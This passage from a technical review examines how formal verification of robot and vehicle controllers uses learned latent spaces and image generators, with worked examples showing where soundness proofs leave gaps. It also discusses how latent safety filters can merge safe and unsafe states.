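The condition on boundaries also needs checking. Reed and colleagues state that their encoder's architecture guarantees it, along with fibers that are in one piece. Neither follows from the restrictions they list. The one-variable function

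h(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) + ln(1 + e⁻ˣ)

satisfies all of them, but h(1) = h(−1), so that fiber consists of two separate points. Its minimum is at x = 0, so if the region is the interval from −1 to 1, one end of the encoded interval comes from the middle of the original. They mention a further test that rules this function out, which is that the encoder's matrix of partial derivatives should have full rank. In other words, small changes to the original state can move the latent state in any direction. Where this holds, an interior state can't land on the boundary of the encoded region.

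The later paper *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set* (Lew, Bonalli and colleagues, 2023) gets a tighter margin from the same full-rank condition when the region also has a smooth boundary. The error then shrinks with the square of the distance between samples. If the encoder leaves a ball of radius 1 unchanged and every boundary point is within 0.1 of a boundary sample, the error is at most 0.005, compared with 0.1 from the simpler argument. In 26 dimensions, such a ball would still need more than 10²⁵ samples. A box has corners, so an engineer would first have to replace it with a slightly larger rounded region.

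### Four case studies

The smallest system has three variables, each between −1 and 1. Each step rotates (x₁, x₂) about the origin by an angle that depends on x₃, then multiplies all three variables by 0.7. The goal is the cube where all three variables are between −0.2 and 0.2. The encoder keeps x₁ and combines x₂ and x₃ into one number. In five runs of the latest version, the method verified an average of 99.999% of the latent space and took about eight minutes to build the abstraction.

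This case removes a real degree of freedom, because all three variables affect the motion. But the system is also very stable. The distance from the origin in the (x₁, x₂) plane is at most √2 and shrinks by 30% per step, so a short calculation by hand shows that every state is in the goal after six steps.

A latent state counts as the goal only if its whole fiber lies in the small cube, so the encoder must produce some values of the combined number only near the origin. A convex function can do this only if it is bowl-shaped, with its lowest point near the origin. The full-rank condition fails at that lowest point, but the boundary condition can still hold for the regions outside the goal, which are the ones whose hulls need a margin.

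Reed and colleagues also tried to verify this system in its original three dimensions. They verified all of it using the known equations, but when they learned the dynamics from data, they couldn't prove that the system ever reaches the goal. The slower variables moved so little that some cells had arrows to themselves, so the abstraction allowed the system to stay in those cells forever. The encoder removed these arrows by mixing slow and fast variables. So a reduction can help by choosing better coordinates as well as by lowering the number of cells.

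The six-variable system adds three variables to the three-variable one, all sines and cosines calculated from x₃. Without obstacles, the method again verified the entire latent space. In the original six dimensions, verification on a coarse grid took 51 minutes and proved that the goal is reached only for states already in it. Reed and colleagues attribute this result to state explosion, the redundant variables and, as in the three-variable case, the slower variables.

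With an obstacle, the verified share of the latent space fell to 47% on average. The obstacle is a box that fills only 0.75% of the original three-dimensional cube, but its latent region also contains safe states. In an earlier version of the paper, Reed and colleagues ran trajectories from the region labelled "no", and roughly 40% hit the obstacle while the rest reached the goal safely. A "no" from this method therefore indicates a risk of failure but doesn't prove it. Building the abstraction took 70 minutes on average over five runs, but the time varied widely, with a standard deviation of 71 minutes.

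The 26-variable robot moves on a floor with several obstacles. Its controller, trained by reinforcement learning, receives 24 range readings of up to 5 units and the direction to the goal. Reed and colleagues used 10,000 data points to train the encoder, 30,000 to train the dynamics model and 1,000 to make its predictions. In the earlier version, training the encoder took 515 seconds, training the dynamics model 67 seconds, and building the first abstraction 681 seconds. Ten refinements took another two hours, most of it spent bounding the Gaussian process's predictions. Each check of the finished abstraction took less than a second.

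The latest version repeats the experiment five times. On average, building the abstraction took 6,239 seconds (about 1.7 hours) and the method verified 48% of the latent space, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points. The rest was undecided or labelled "no". Some safe and unsafe trajectories started in the same latent cell near an obstacle, so the method could not have labelled that cell "yes". These percentages are shares of latent volume, and the encoder may stretch some parts of the floor more than others, so the robot isn't necessarily safe from 48% of its possible positions.

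In the fourth case, from the earlier version, the same kind of robot has to visit two goals while always avoiding one obstacle. Its controller has no memory, so it can't use which goal the robot has already visited to decide what to do. One trajectory spent much of a simulated minute circling inside the first goal. After five refinements, the method had identified most of the space from which Reed and colleagues think success is possible. The method did better here than with several obstacles, partly because fewer obstacles cause fewer jumps in the range readings.

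### What the robot example tests

As long as the walls don't move, the robot's position determines all 24 range readings. Reed and colleagues therefore expected two latent numbers to be enough, and the latent space they obtained looks like a flipped and rescaled version of the floor. The encoder in effect recovered the robot's position, which was already among the 26 variables. An engineer could have dropped the readings, fitted the Gaussian process to position alone, and built a two-dimensional grid in which each position has exactly one successor.

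Going from 26 variables to two doesn't show that the method can compress 26 degrees of freedom. Suppose the room also contains a person who can walk anywhere, and the two latent numbers still encode only the robot's position. Each latent point then corresponds to some states in which the person is standing right next to the robot. The abstraction would remain sound, but it couldn't certify any cell as free of collisions.

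An encoder would be more useful if nobody had recorded the position, for instance if the robot had only a camera. But an engineer would then need another way, such as a simulator, to sample the possible images within each unsafe region. The method also requires the recorded variables to determine the next state completely. They don't when there is noise, which Reed and colleagues list as an open problem.

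The range jumps are a more serious problem for soundness. When a reading jumps at the corner of an obstacle, the controller's command can jump too, and with it the robot's next position. The error bound σB requires a finite norm B, but the kernel Reed and colleagues used (the part of a Gaussian process that determines which functions it can represent) gives a finite norm only to very smooth functions. They acknowledge that the robot's dynamics fall outside this class, so they verify a set of continuous functions that captures the jump, which makes the result more conservative. The edges of the unverified regions coincide with the jumps.

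This answer makes sense for the sets, because a set of successors can include the states on both sides of a jump, but it doesn't supply the constant B. In the latest version, Reed and colleagues argue that continuous dynamics automatically have a finite norm in a suitable Sobolev space, a class of functions with limits on their derivatives. In fact, although every function in such a space is continuous, many continuous functions have an infinite norm there.

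They also suggest deriving B from a Lipschitz constant, which an engineer could estimate from samples if the dynamics are unknown. Near a jump, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose a reading changes by 3 units as the robot moves one millimetre. Samples ten centimetres apart would give an estimate of 30 units per metre, but the true rate is at least 3,000. If B is too small, the verifier expands its predictions too little and may leave out an arrow to an unsafe cell. The verdict "yes" could then be wrong, and the 99.99% confidence doesn't cover this error.

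The hidden coordinate raises a similar issue, because the proof assumes that the latent state and c together determine the successor exactly. Reed and colleagues argue that trained networks can come arbitrarily close to this, given enough data. A strict proof would require bounding the remaining difference and adding it to the margin.

### Reduced models with error bounds

Model-order reduction is an older way to verify a system in fewer dimensions. Control engineers replace the system with one that has fewer variables and bound how far apart the two can get. They then enlarge every obstacle by that bound and verify the smaller system.

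For example, suppose a system has two variables that start between −1 and 1 and follow the rules

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + 0.1y(k)

y(k+1) = 0.2y(k)

The reduced model is one-dimensional: it drops y and uses x(k+1) = 0.9x(k). Its error is at most 0.1 after one step and 0.11 after two, and then the bound falls because y soon becomes negligible. An engineer can therefore enlarge every obstacle by 0.11 and verify the reduced model.

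Inclusion dynamics give a much looser result here. If the encoder keeps only x, the fiber of each latent state contains every y from −1 to 1, so the successor can be anywhere within 0.1 of 0.9x. Because the latent state doesn't include y's decay, the inclusion allows the worst value of y again at every step. Latent paths can therefore drift almost 1 away from the reduced model, about nine times as far as any real trajectory. An encoder that included y in the latent number might avoid some of this drift, as mixing slow and fast variables helped in the three-variable case.

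However, computing the bound of 0.11 requires knowing both equations. Samari and colleagues point out that engineers need a precise model of the original system to derive the reduced one and to bound the difference between them. They also note that a reduced model still has infinitely many states, so engineers commonly build a finite abstraction of it afterwards.

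## What does a proof about generated images cover?

Nobody has equations for the images a camera will produce, so researchers often train a neural network to generate them from the system's physical state, then verify the controller on the generated images. The proof covers every image the network can produce from a stated range of inputs. It extends to the actual camera only if the controller reacts the same way to the camera's images, and so far researchers have checked that only on samples, mostly from simulators.

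### An aircraft that steers by camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) introduced the approach with an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. Its state has two variables, the distance from the centre line and the heading error, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway. A camera on the wing takes colour pictures of 200 × 360 pixels, and software shrinks them to 8 × 16 grey pixels, or 128 numbers. A neural network estimates the state from the small picture, and a simple rule turns the estimate into a steering angle.

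A grid over the pixels is impractical because even two shades per pixel give 2¹²⁸ possible pictures, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Katz and colleagues instead trained a conditional GAN, a picture generator that takes the state and two latent variables as inputs. The latent variables stand for everything else that changes the picture, such as how far along the runway the aircraft is. They then trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, because the original was hard to verify. Joining the smaller network to the controller gives a single network that turns four numbers into a steering command.

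The grid divides 22 metres of sideways position and 60 degrees of heading into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool bounds the steering angle over every state in the cell and every latent value between −0.8 and 0.8. The equations of motion turn those bounds into a box of possible next states, and the cell gets an arrow to every cell the box overlaps.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) repeats the calculation for aircraft that start up to 10 metres from the centre line with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. After 22 seconds the set of reachable cells stopped changing, at 661 cells near the centre line. This proves that the controller brings the aircraft back towards the centre, at least when its input is generated images. It doesn't prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, because one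 that starts at the edge and points outwards will leave it whatever the controller does.

Cai and colleagues also reduced the number of false arrows. They cut the final set to 383 cells by tracking how the steering depends on the exact state within a cell, and to 240 by analysing two control steps at once. The first version took 51 hours of computing and the second took 3,955, which is 77 times as long for a set about 37% smaller.

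The number of cells depends on the aircraft's two state variables, not on the image's 128 pixels. Larger images make each cell slower to check but don't increase the number of cells. In that respect, the generator fits the argument that state explosion is overstated.

### From the generator to the camera

Let G be the generator, C the controller and f the rule for the aircraft's motion. The theorem says that for every starting state and every sequence of latent values z(0), z(1), … within the chosen limits, the trajectory

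s(k+1) = f(s(k), C(G(s(k), z(k))))

stays inside the computed cells. On a real aircraft, the camera's picture replaces G(s(k), z(k)). The proof carries over if, for every picture the camera could take in a given state, some permitted latent value leads the controller to the same command. The pictures themselves don't have to match. In the original method it is even enough for the command to lie within the steering bounds for the current cell. An engineer can test this on any recorded picture by running the controller on it, as long as they know the state in which the camera took it. They can't test it on pictures that nobody has taken.

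The theorem also assumes that the controller issues one command per second. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) needed a different method for an aircraft that steers continuously, because the usual analysis adds a small error at every control step. They approximate the joined network by a linear function in each region and add a margin for the approximation error. They still use the generator, and note that there is no established way to model the range of images a system might meet in the real world.

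The generator has four inputs, so its pictures form a set of at most four dimensions in the 128-dimensional pixel space. A little independent noise in each pixel moves almost every real picture off that set, as happens with the laser-guided robot's readings. A proof could allow for the noise by covering every picture within a small distance of a generated one, but this would add 128 inputs to the network. Katz and colleagues left pixel noise to future work, and later researchers have mostly changed the generator instead.

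### How close the generated pictures come

To check the generator, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training picture to the nearest generated one. Recall at a given distance is the share of training pictures that have a generated picture within that distance. *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (Katz, 2023) compares two versions of the generator by plotting the recall of each for distances up to 2.5.

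In a related test, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, compared 1,002 pictures of the runway, pixel by pixel, with pictures generated for the same states with the latent variables at the middle of their range. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square error was 0.0414 for a retrained copy of the large generator and 0.0407 for the small one. Over 128 pixels, these are distances of about 0.47 and 0.46. The nearest generated picture may be closer, since they didn't search over the latent values. But the small generator learned from a network that had been trained on these pictures.

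A distance of 0.46 can mean an error of 4% in every pixel or an error of 46% in one. The controller may ignore the first and react strongly to the second. Suppose an engineer can prove that the steering angle changes by at most K degrees per unit of distance. Widening the steering bounds by 0.46K degrees then covers any picture within 0.46 of one generated for the same state. (A close match to a picture generated for some other state doesn't help, and may mean that the controller will confuse the two.)

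Even with such a bound, recall covers only the pictures that someone has measured. If 99% of the training pictures have a close match, the other 1% can be arbitrarily far from anything the generator produces. A good average also doesn't limit how far the next picture can be from the generator's output, and that picture might show a snow-covered runway or a fuel truck.

The "real" pictures in these comparisons come from simulators. The runway is from X-Plane, a flight simulator, and most of the road scenes in later work are from CARLA, a driving simulator. Even a generator that passed the test perfectly would have reproduced the simulator's camera rather than a real one.

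### Braking for a stopped car

Cai and colleagues also verified a car that must brake for a stationary vehicle. Its state consists of distance and speed, and the generator turns the distance and four latent variables into a 32 × 32 pixel image. They divided the states into 10,000 cells. With 20 commands per second, they proved 2,669 cells safe and found failures in 3,463 by simulation, which left 3,868 undecided.

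Two years later, Akinwande and colleagues settled every cell for the same generator, proving 6,536 safe and finding at least one failing trajectory in each of the other 3,464. The work took 1,043 hours on graphics processors, nearly all of it on the cells that Cai and colleagues had left unresolved. Working backwards from a collision as well as forwards from the starting cell helped most.

This complete result covers a very narrow set of pictures. Cai and colleagues list the generator's four latent variables as draws from a standard normal distribution, but the proof restricts each one to between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw has about a 0.8% chance of falling in that range for one variable, and about four in a billion for all four. The proof therefore covers little more than one picture per distance. Those pictures also aren't very accurate. When Akinwande and colleagues compared them with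 2,487 simulator pictures, the typical error was 19% of the full brightness range, and the structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical pictures, was 0.449. Differences in the training scenes, which are unpublished, may explain part of the mismatch.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the latent variables, so each state produces exactly one picture. They also train the generator so that the controller responds to a generated picture as it would to the original, which is closer to what the proof needs than matching pixels. On four simulated tasks, the bounds on how well the system meets its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a conditional GAN. Bounds get narrower when there are fewer pictures to cover. Using one picture per state is reasonable in a simple game whose picture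 depends only on the positions of the objects, but on a road it would leave out changes in light and weather.

Geng and colleagues then ran the controller from 20 starting states, once with generated pictures and once with the simulator's. On average, the two sets of trajectories differed by less than 1% of the state range on three tasks and by 4.45% on a braking task. Individual trajectories could differ by more, and they say that their certificates hold only for the system with generated pictures. The number of state variables also still matters. When they also let the brake's strength and the car's natural deceleration vary, for four variables in total, 56% of the starting set remained undecided after 800 seconds, even though each trajectory lasted only 20 steps.

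Akinwande and colleagues instead give the latent variable a physical meaning. Their colour generator takes as input the distance to the obstacle and the altitude of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. "Safe" then means safe at any of these sun altitudes, which an engineer can understand and question. The generated pictures are also more faithful, with a structural similarity of 0.823. After 550 hours of computing, they had proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 unresolved, nearly all of them not yet analysed. But they have no formal guarantee linking the generator to a camera, and sun altitude is only one of the conditions that vary on a road.

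Image generators have since become a regular test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark in which the tools check whether a generated picture shows a vehicle at the requested distance. The discriminator, which was trained alongside the generator to distinguish generated pictures from the training pictures, judges the distance. A proof in this benchmark shows that the two learned networks agree, but both could be wrong about the distance.

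### Polytopes in a latent space

In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) check single steering decisions rather than whole trajectories, and they generate pictures without specifying a physical state. They train a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over its latent states, to compress driving pictures of 80 × 64 pixels from 5,120 numbers to eight. They then group the latent states by steering command and take the convex hull of samples from each group, which is a polytope, a shape with flat faces. A verification tool checks whether the controller gives a command from the right group for every picture decoded from the polytope.

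Most checks took less than a second. The same tool took almost ten times as long to bound the controller's response directly over the 5,120 pixels. This increase is modest for 640 times as many inputs because the tool passes bounds through the network instead of building a grid over the inputs.

Parameshwaran and Wang support the method with a theorem. If D is the decoder, F the controller and P a polytope, then

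min F(x) over all pictures x in D(P) = min F(D(z)) over all z in P

This is true by definition, because D(P) is the set of pictures that D produces from P, so both sides range over the same commands. But the proof's further conclusion, that optimising over the latent polytope is equivalent to optimising over the original pictures, doesn't follow.

For example, suppose that a picture has two pixels, and the decoder turns a latent number z between 0 and 1 into the picture (z, z). Let the controller's command be F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 5|x₁ − x₂|. The two pixels in every decoded picture are equal, so the command lies between 0 and 1. But a camera picture of (0.5, 0.3) gives a command of 1.5. Even an exhaustive search of the latent space would miss this command, because the decoder can't produce that picture.

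One of their assumptions can repair the argument. They assume that replacing a picture with its reconstruction changes the controller's command by at most ε, and aim for an ε of about 1% of the command. If a camera picture meets this condition and encodes to a point in the polytope, its command lies within ε of the verified range. Training can't ensure that new pictures meet the ε bound, but a car could check each one while driving by running the encoder, decoder and controller on it. The same gap appears in earlier proofs with autoencoders, as *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM-Based Specifications* (2023) describes them. Those proofs apply to every picture whose encoding lies on a chosen line segment, but the network under test receives the reconstruction rather than the picture.

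The polytopes also leave out a large part of the latent space. Parameshwaran and Wang use only samples within two standard deviations of a group's mean. That distance would include 95% of a one-dimensional normal distribution, but only about 14% of an eight-dimensional one with equal spread in each dimension. They suggest enlarging the polytope slightly to include edge cases, but the enlargement of 0.05 in their example makes little difference to how much is left out.

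The way pictures are grouped can hide the controller's mistakes. In most of the paper, a picture's label is the command from the simulator's autopilot, but the formal definition uses the controller's own command. Under that definition, if the controller mistakes a left-hand bend for a right-hand one, the picture goes in the right-turn group and the mistake counts as correct.

### Finding faults with generated pictures

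These objections concern the verdict "safe". A failure is more informative, because it comes with a specific picture and the command the controller gives for it. An engineer can look at the picture and decide whether a camera would take it. A successful proof covers infinitely many pictures, which no amount of simulation can do.

In tests by Parameshwaran and Wang, two controllers met all five requirements on clean pictures. When brightness could vary by 20%, the smaller controller no longer kept its steering within the required range on moderate right-hand bends. The larger one failed the same requirement only when brightness could vary by 50%. The researchers trained a new autoencoder for each range of brightness, so a failure might come from a badly decoded picture. An engineer should confirm it on an original picture with the same change in brightness.

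In the braking results, 3,464 of the 10,000 cells fail. Akinwande and colleagues give the car's maximum deceleration as 7.93 metres per second squared, so at 30 metres per second it needs about 57 metres to stop. By the same calculation, roughly 3,300 cells contain a state from which even immediate full braking can't prevent a collision. That leaves fewer than 200 failing cells in which the controller must be at fault. Those are the useful ones to investigate, and an engineer could recreate their distance and lighting on a test track to see whether the car brakes too late there as well. Akinwande and colleagues cite a study of two-armed robots in which failures found with a world model also occurred on the real system.

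## Can compression merge safe states with unsafe ones?

A latent state's fiber, the set of original states that the encoder maps to it, can contain both safe and unsafe states. A check that uses only the latent state will then be wrong about some of them. The inclusion dynamics of Reed and colleagues keep a proof sound in this case, but they leave the safe states uncertified along with the unsafe ones. How much is lost depends on what information the encoder keeps. In a recent navigation experiment, changing the encoder halved the share of safe actions that a robot had to reject.

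### One verdict for a whole fiber

A safety filter is a program that checks each action a robot is about to take and substitutes a backup action, such as braking, if the check fails. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, call a fiber contaminated for an action if that action is safe from one state in the fiber and unsafe from another. The proof that a filter errs on such a fiber takes two lines:

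1. If states x and x′ have the same latent state z, a filter r that receives only the latent state and the action u returns the same verdict, r(z, u), for both.
2. If u is safe from x and unsafe from x′, that verdict is wrong for one of them.

The argument doesn't depend on how the filter works, so a larger classifier or a latent barrier function would fail in the same way.

Two states can merge at the sensor or at the encoder. The sensor turns the state x into a reading g(x), and the encoder turns the reading into a latent state E(g(x)). If two states give the same reading, every encoder maps them to the same latent state, and only another sensor or a longer history of readings can separate them. If the readings differ but the latent states don't, the encoder discarded the difference, and a different encoder could keep it.

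### What the camera never recorded

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax was not supposed to exceed 72 °C. With a world model trained only on colour images, the safety filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. When the model was also trained on infrared images, which show temperature, the filter lifted the pan every time.

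A simple classifier using the encoder's output removed 22% of the uncertainty about overheating for colour images and 80% for infrared. The colour classifier was still right 87% of the time, but mostly because the wax was usually safe. When safe and unsafe cases were weighted equally, its accuracy fell to 63%.

A low score on this test could be caused by either the camera or the encoder. To improve the encoder, Kim and colleagues trained it to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones. The score stayed low, at 15%, which suggests that the colour images contain little information about temperature. Even so, the new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though generally earlier than the filter with infrared input and at more variable temperatures. The model seems to have learned that lifting the pan is safer than leaving it, without learning how hot the wax was.

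In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Kim and colleagues tuned the filters to let about 12% of spills through. The robot poured 14% of the full bottles whether it had a touch sensor or only a camera, but it poured 60% of the empty ones with the touch sensor and 18% with only the camera. Full and empty bottles look the same from outside, so the camera-only filter treated them almost identically and stopped the robot from tipping most of the empty ones.

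### A margin for errors in the latent dynamics

Even if the encoder keeps everything relevant to safety, the latent model may predict the motion slightly wrongly. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, calculate the margin this requires. They use a barrier function φ on the latent space and a controller that keeps it from falling too fast. According to the latent model,

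dφ/dt ≥ −αφ

for some positive rate α. If φ starts positive, it can approach zero but never cross it. Now let γ be the largest difference between the latent state's true velocity and the model's prediction, anywhere in the region of interest, and let L be the steepest slope of φ. The real system satisfies the weaker condition

dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lγ

When φ has dropped to −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero, so φ can't fall any further. The margin is therefore

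σ = Lγ/α

For example, Lutkus and colleagues simulate two vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The encoder reduces six numbers to three: the vehicles' relative position and the heading of the controlled vehicle. A disturbance missing from the model can push the vehicles together at a speed of up to 1. With α = 2 and φ equal to the distance minus 5, L is 1 and the margin is 0.5. At a distance of 4.5, φ is −0.5, so the controller commands the vehicles to separate at a speed of at least 2 × 0.5 = 1, enough to cancel the disturbance. A barrier designed to keep the vehicles 5 units apart therefore guarantees a distance of at least 4.5.

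No fiber here contains both safe and unsafe states, because the latent state includes the distance between the vehicles. In general, the theorem certifies only latent states that no unsafe state maps to, so a single unsafe state rules out its whole fiber. If every fiber contains an unsafe state, the theorem is still true but certifies no states.

### A margin for differences within a fiber

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, measure how much safety can vary within a fiber. Let h(x) measure the safety of the original state, for instance as its distance from the edge of a track, so that x is safe when h(x) ≥ 0. Choose one reachable reference state x_z in each fiber. The fiber defect is

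D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x), over all reachable states x in the fiber of z

As long as φ(z) is never greater than h(x_z), every reachable state satisfies

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z)

Since φ can fall to −σ, the real safety measure can fall to −(σ + D), where D is the largest defect of any reachable fiber. To guarantee safety, the controller has to keep φ at or above σ + D in the latent model.

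A system with two variables, x and y, illustrates the defect. Suppose x stays at 0.5, y changes at the rate x − ay, and the safety measure is h = 1 − x − y/2. The encoder keeps only x, and the latent barrier φ = 1 − x stays at 0.5. If a = 0.8 and y starts between −0.5 and 0.8, y moves towards 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and never exceeds 0.8. With y = 0 as the reference, the defect is 0.8/2 = 0.4, so h never falls below 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

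If a is 0.4 instead, y approaches 1.25 and h drops to about −0.125, which is unsafe, but the latent barrier is still 0.5. The latent model's error is zero in both cases, because the model only has to predict that x doesn't move. If a is negative, y can grow without limit, the defect is infinite, and no latent certificate exists.

The same thing can happen with a cart that balances a pole if the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with identical latent histories. One cart ran off the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other ran off the opposite end after 9 seconds. No monitor that receives only the latent states and actions could have distinguished the runs, even with perfect memory.

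They then trained 60 encoders that compressed the cart's four state variables into two numbers. For half of them, the training loss included a term requiring the cart's position to be readable from the latent state. This term reduced the median estimated defect from 0.803 to 0.032, on a scale where the centre of the track scores 1 and its edges score 0. With both margins applied, 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra term had some region left to certify. None of the others did, although their latent models were slightly more accurate on average. The defect estimates come from samples, so they can help an engineer choose an encoder but can't certify one.

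### Counting the merged transitions

Calculating the fiber defect requires the original state and a numerical safety measure, but engineers often have only logged transitions, each labeled by whether it turned out safe. Two camera recordings almost never have exactly the same latent state, so Mootz, Amani and Akhavian group similar latent states and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

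The overlap is a minimum refusal rate. Suppose cell j contains aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ unsafe ones, and a filter gives one verdict per cell. To accept no unsafe transition in the data, it must refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1, along with the aⱼ safe transitions in that cell. The share of safe transitions it refuses is therefore at least

(sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

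which is the overlap. A filter that refuses only those cells refuses exactly this share, so no higher minimum is possible.

For example, suppose one cell has 50 safe transitions and no unsafe ones, another has 30 safe and 1 unsafe, and a third has 20 safe and 10 unsafe. The overlap is (30 + 20)/100, or 50%, and more than half of it is due to a single unsafe transition. The overlap also depends on cell size. If every transition had its own cell, it would be zero for any encoder. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but a single figure means little.

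### A ball, a maze and a block

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian compared three encoders in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. Each episode has a block in a random place. The encoders receive two camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

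The planner latent comes from a world model trained without safety labels. The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of model, but one also trained to predict safety labels. The safety latent comes from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, while the planner keeps using the original world model. A classifier trained on each latent space acts as the filter, and conformal calibration sets its threshold to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

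| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the latent state | 192 | 192 | 20 |
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, when the block is the hazard | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. With the safety latent's filter, these figures fell to 6% and 1%. The other two filters kept wall contacts to at most 1% but stopped the ball short of most goals.

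To check whether the encoders kept information about the block, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that were identical except for the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The planner latent's filter gave the same result for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. The safety latent's filter got both scenes right in 86% of pairs.

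The planner latent's filter met the 2% target overall even though it can't detect the block. It accepted about 2% of all unsafe actions, but 15% of those where the block was the hazard. The walls never move, so a filter can avoid them using only the ball's position and velocity.

The experiment uses one maze and one world model, and the planner latent and the jointly trained latent each come from a single training run. The safety encoder also has a different architecture from the other two, so some of its advantage may come from the architecture rather than the labels.

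### Why training for prediction can discard a decisive variable

The planner's encoder received images of the block but discarded the block's state, probably because of its training objective. Many recent world models are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict the next latent state instead of the next image. Because the encoder also produces the target, training can reduce the prediction error by dropping whatever is hard to predict. An extra term in the loss stops the encoder from mapping everything to one point, but doesn't specify which variables to keep.

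Suppose a system has one variable that halves at every step and another that doubles. An encoder that keeps only the halving variable allows perfect predictions, even as the doubling variable grows until the system fails. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that a standard JEPA objective can reach its minimum with every unstable variable missing from the latent state. To prevent this, they add a second network that infers the robot's actions from the latent states, as Ivashkov and colleagues do. For linear systems, they prove that if the actions are inferred exactly, the latent state preserves every direction in which they can move the system's state.

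But the planner latent in the maze came from a model trained with this remedy, and it still left out the block. The robot's actions can't move the block, just as the agent in Ivashkov and colleagues' work couldn't move the random dot that their encoder left out.

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) argue in *Predictive Closure* that an encoder may keep the colour of a random traffic light, even though no model can predict the next colour, if the current colour helps to predict something else, such as whether a cyclist will stop. They tested this with a simulated light that influenced which of two images would change next. The stronger the influence, the more accurately a classifier could read the light's colour from the latent state.

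This reply helps only when the variable improves predictions during training. Levy and colleagues cite an experiment by Pendharkar in which a random cue determined which action earned a reward. The cue predicted nothing else in the images, the training objective didn't include the reward, and the encoder kept almost no trace of the cue. Similarly, if a variable matters only in rare accidents and affects one step in 100,000, keeping it improves the average prediction very little.

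Training an encoder to reconstruct the whole image doesn't guarantee that it keeps small hazards either. A warning light of 2 × 2 pixels makes up about 0.1% of a 64 × 64 image, so leaving it out barely changes the average error over all pixels. *TaskSense* (2026) reports that models trained this way perform much worse when the objects that matter occupy a small part of a cluttered scene. For this reason, Geng and colleagues train their image generator with more weight on the pixels that affect the controller.

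An encoder can also lose a variable when its latent space is large enough to hold it. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a world model of the video game Pong with 192 latent numbers, although six were enough to describe the positions and the score. With the default settings, the latent state encoded the slowly changing scoreboard but not the ball. Other settings recovered most of the information about the ball, so the omission was partly due to tuning.

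Safety labels change what the training rewards, which is why the separate encoder in the maze recovered most of the information about the block. It can't recover anything the camera missed, and training doesn't reward it for keeping information about a hazard that never affects the labels. Even in the maze, it left 9% of the scene pairs in the same cell.

### Cheaper grids and more merging

A grid over a lower-dimensional latent space needs fewer cells but is more likely to merge safe states with unsafe ones. A grid of one-metre squares over the laser-guided robot's position has 100 cells, but none can be certified as free of collisions once a person shares the room. Adding the person's position to the latent state separates the safe states from the unsafe ones and raises the count to 10,000. Predicting where the person will go may also require their velocity, which would raise the count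 to a million at ten cells per axis.

An encoder with too little capacity may drop the wrong variable. In *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm and an object that moves only when the arm touches it, and gave the encoder too few latent numbers to describe both. One training method represented the arm very accurately but lost the object in about half of the runs. Another kept the object but represented the arm less accurately.

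Merging states does no harm if they are all equally safe and remain so, and a small latent space that keeps the right variables can be better than a large one. In the maze, the 20-number safety latent merged far fewer safe transitions with unsafe ones than the 192-number planner latent did. But 20 numbers are still too many for a grid. A grid with ten cells per axis would have 10²⁰ cells, and a computer that visited a billion of them a second would need about 3,000 years.

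Using fewer, larger cells merges safe and unsafe states again. When Mootz, Amani and Akhavian divided the safety latent into 200 cells, the overlap was 37%, rising to about 45% with 100 cells and about 53% with 50. Part of this increase occurs because a larger cell contains more recordings and so is more likely to include an unsafe one. For the planner latent, smaller cells wouldn't reveal the block, because moving the block changes the latent state by only about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between scenes.

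## Do dangerous states lie outside the set that the data shows?

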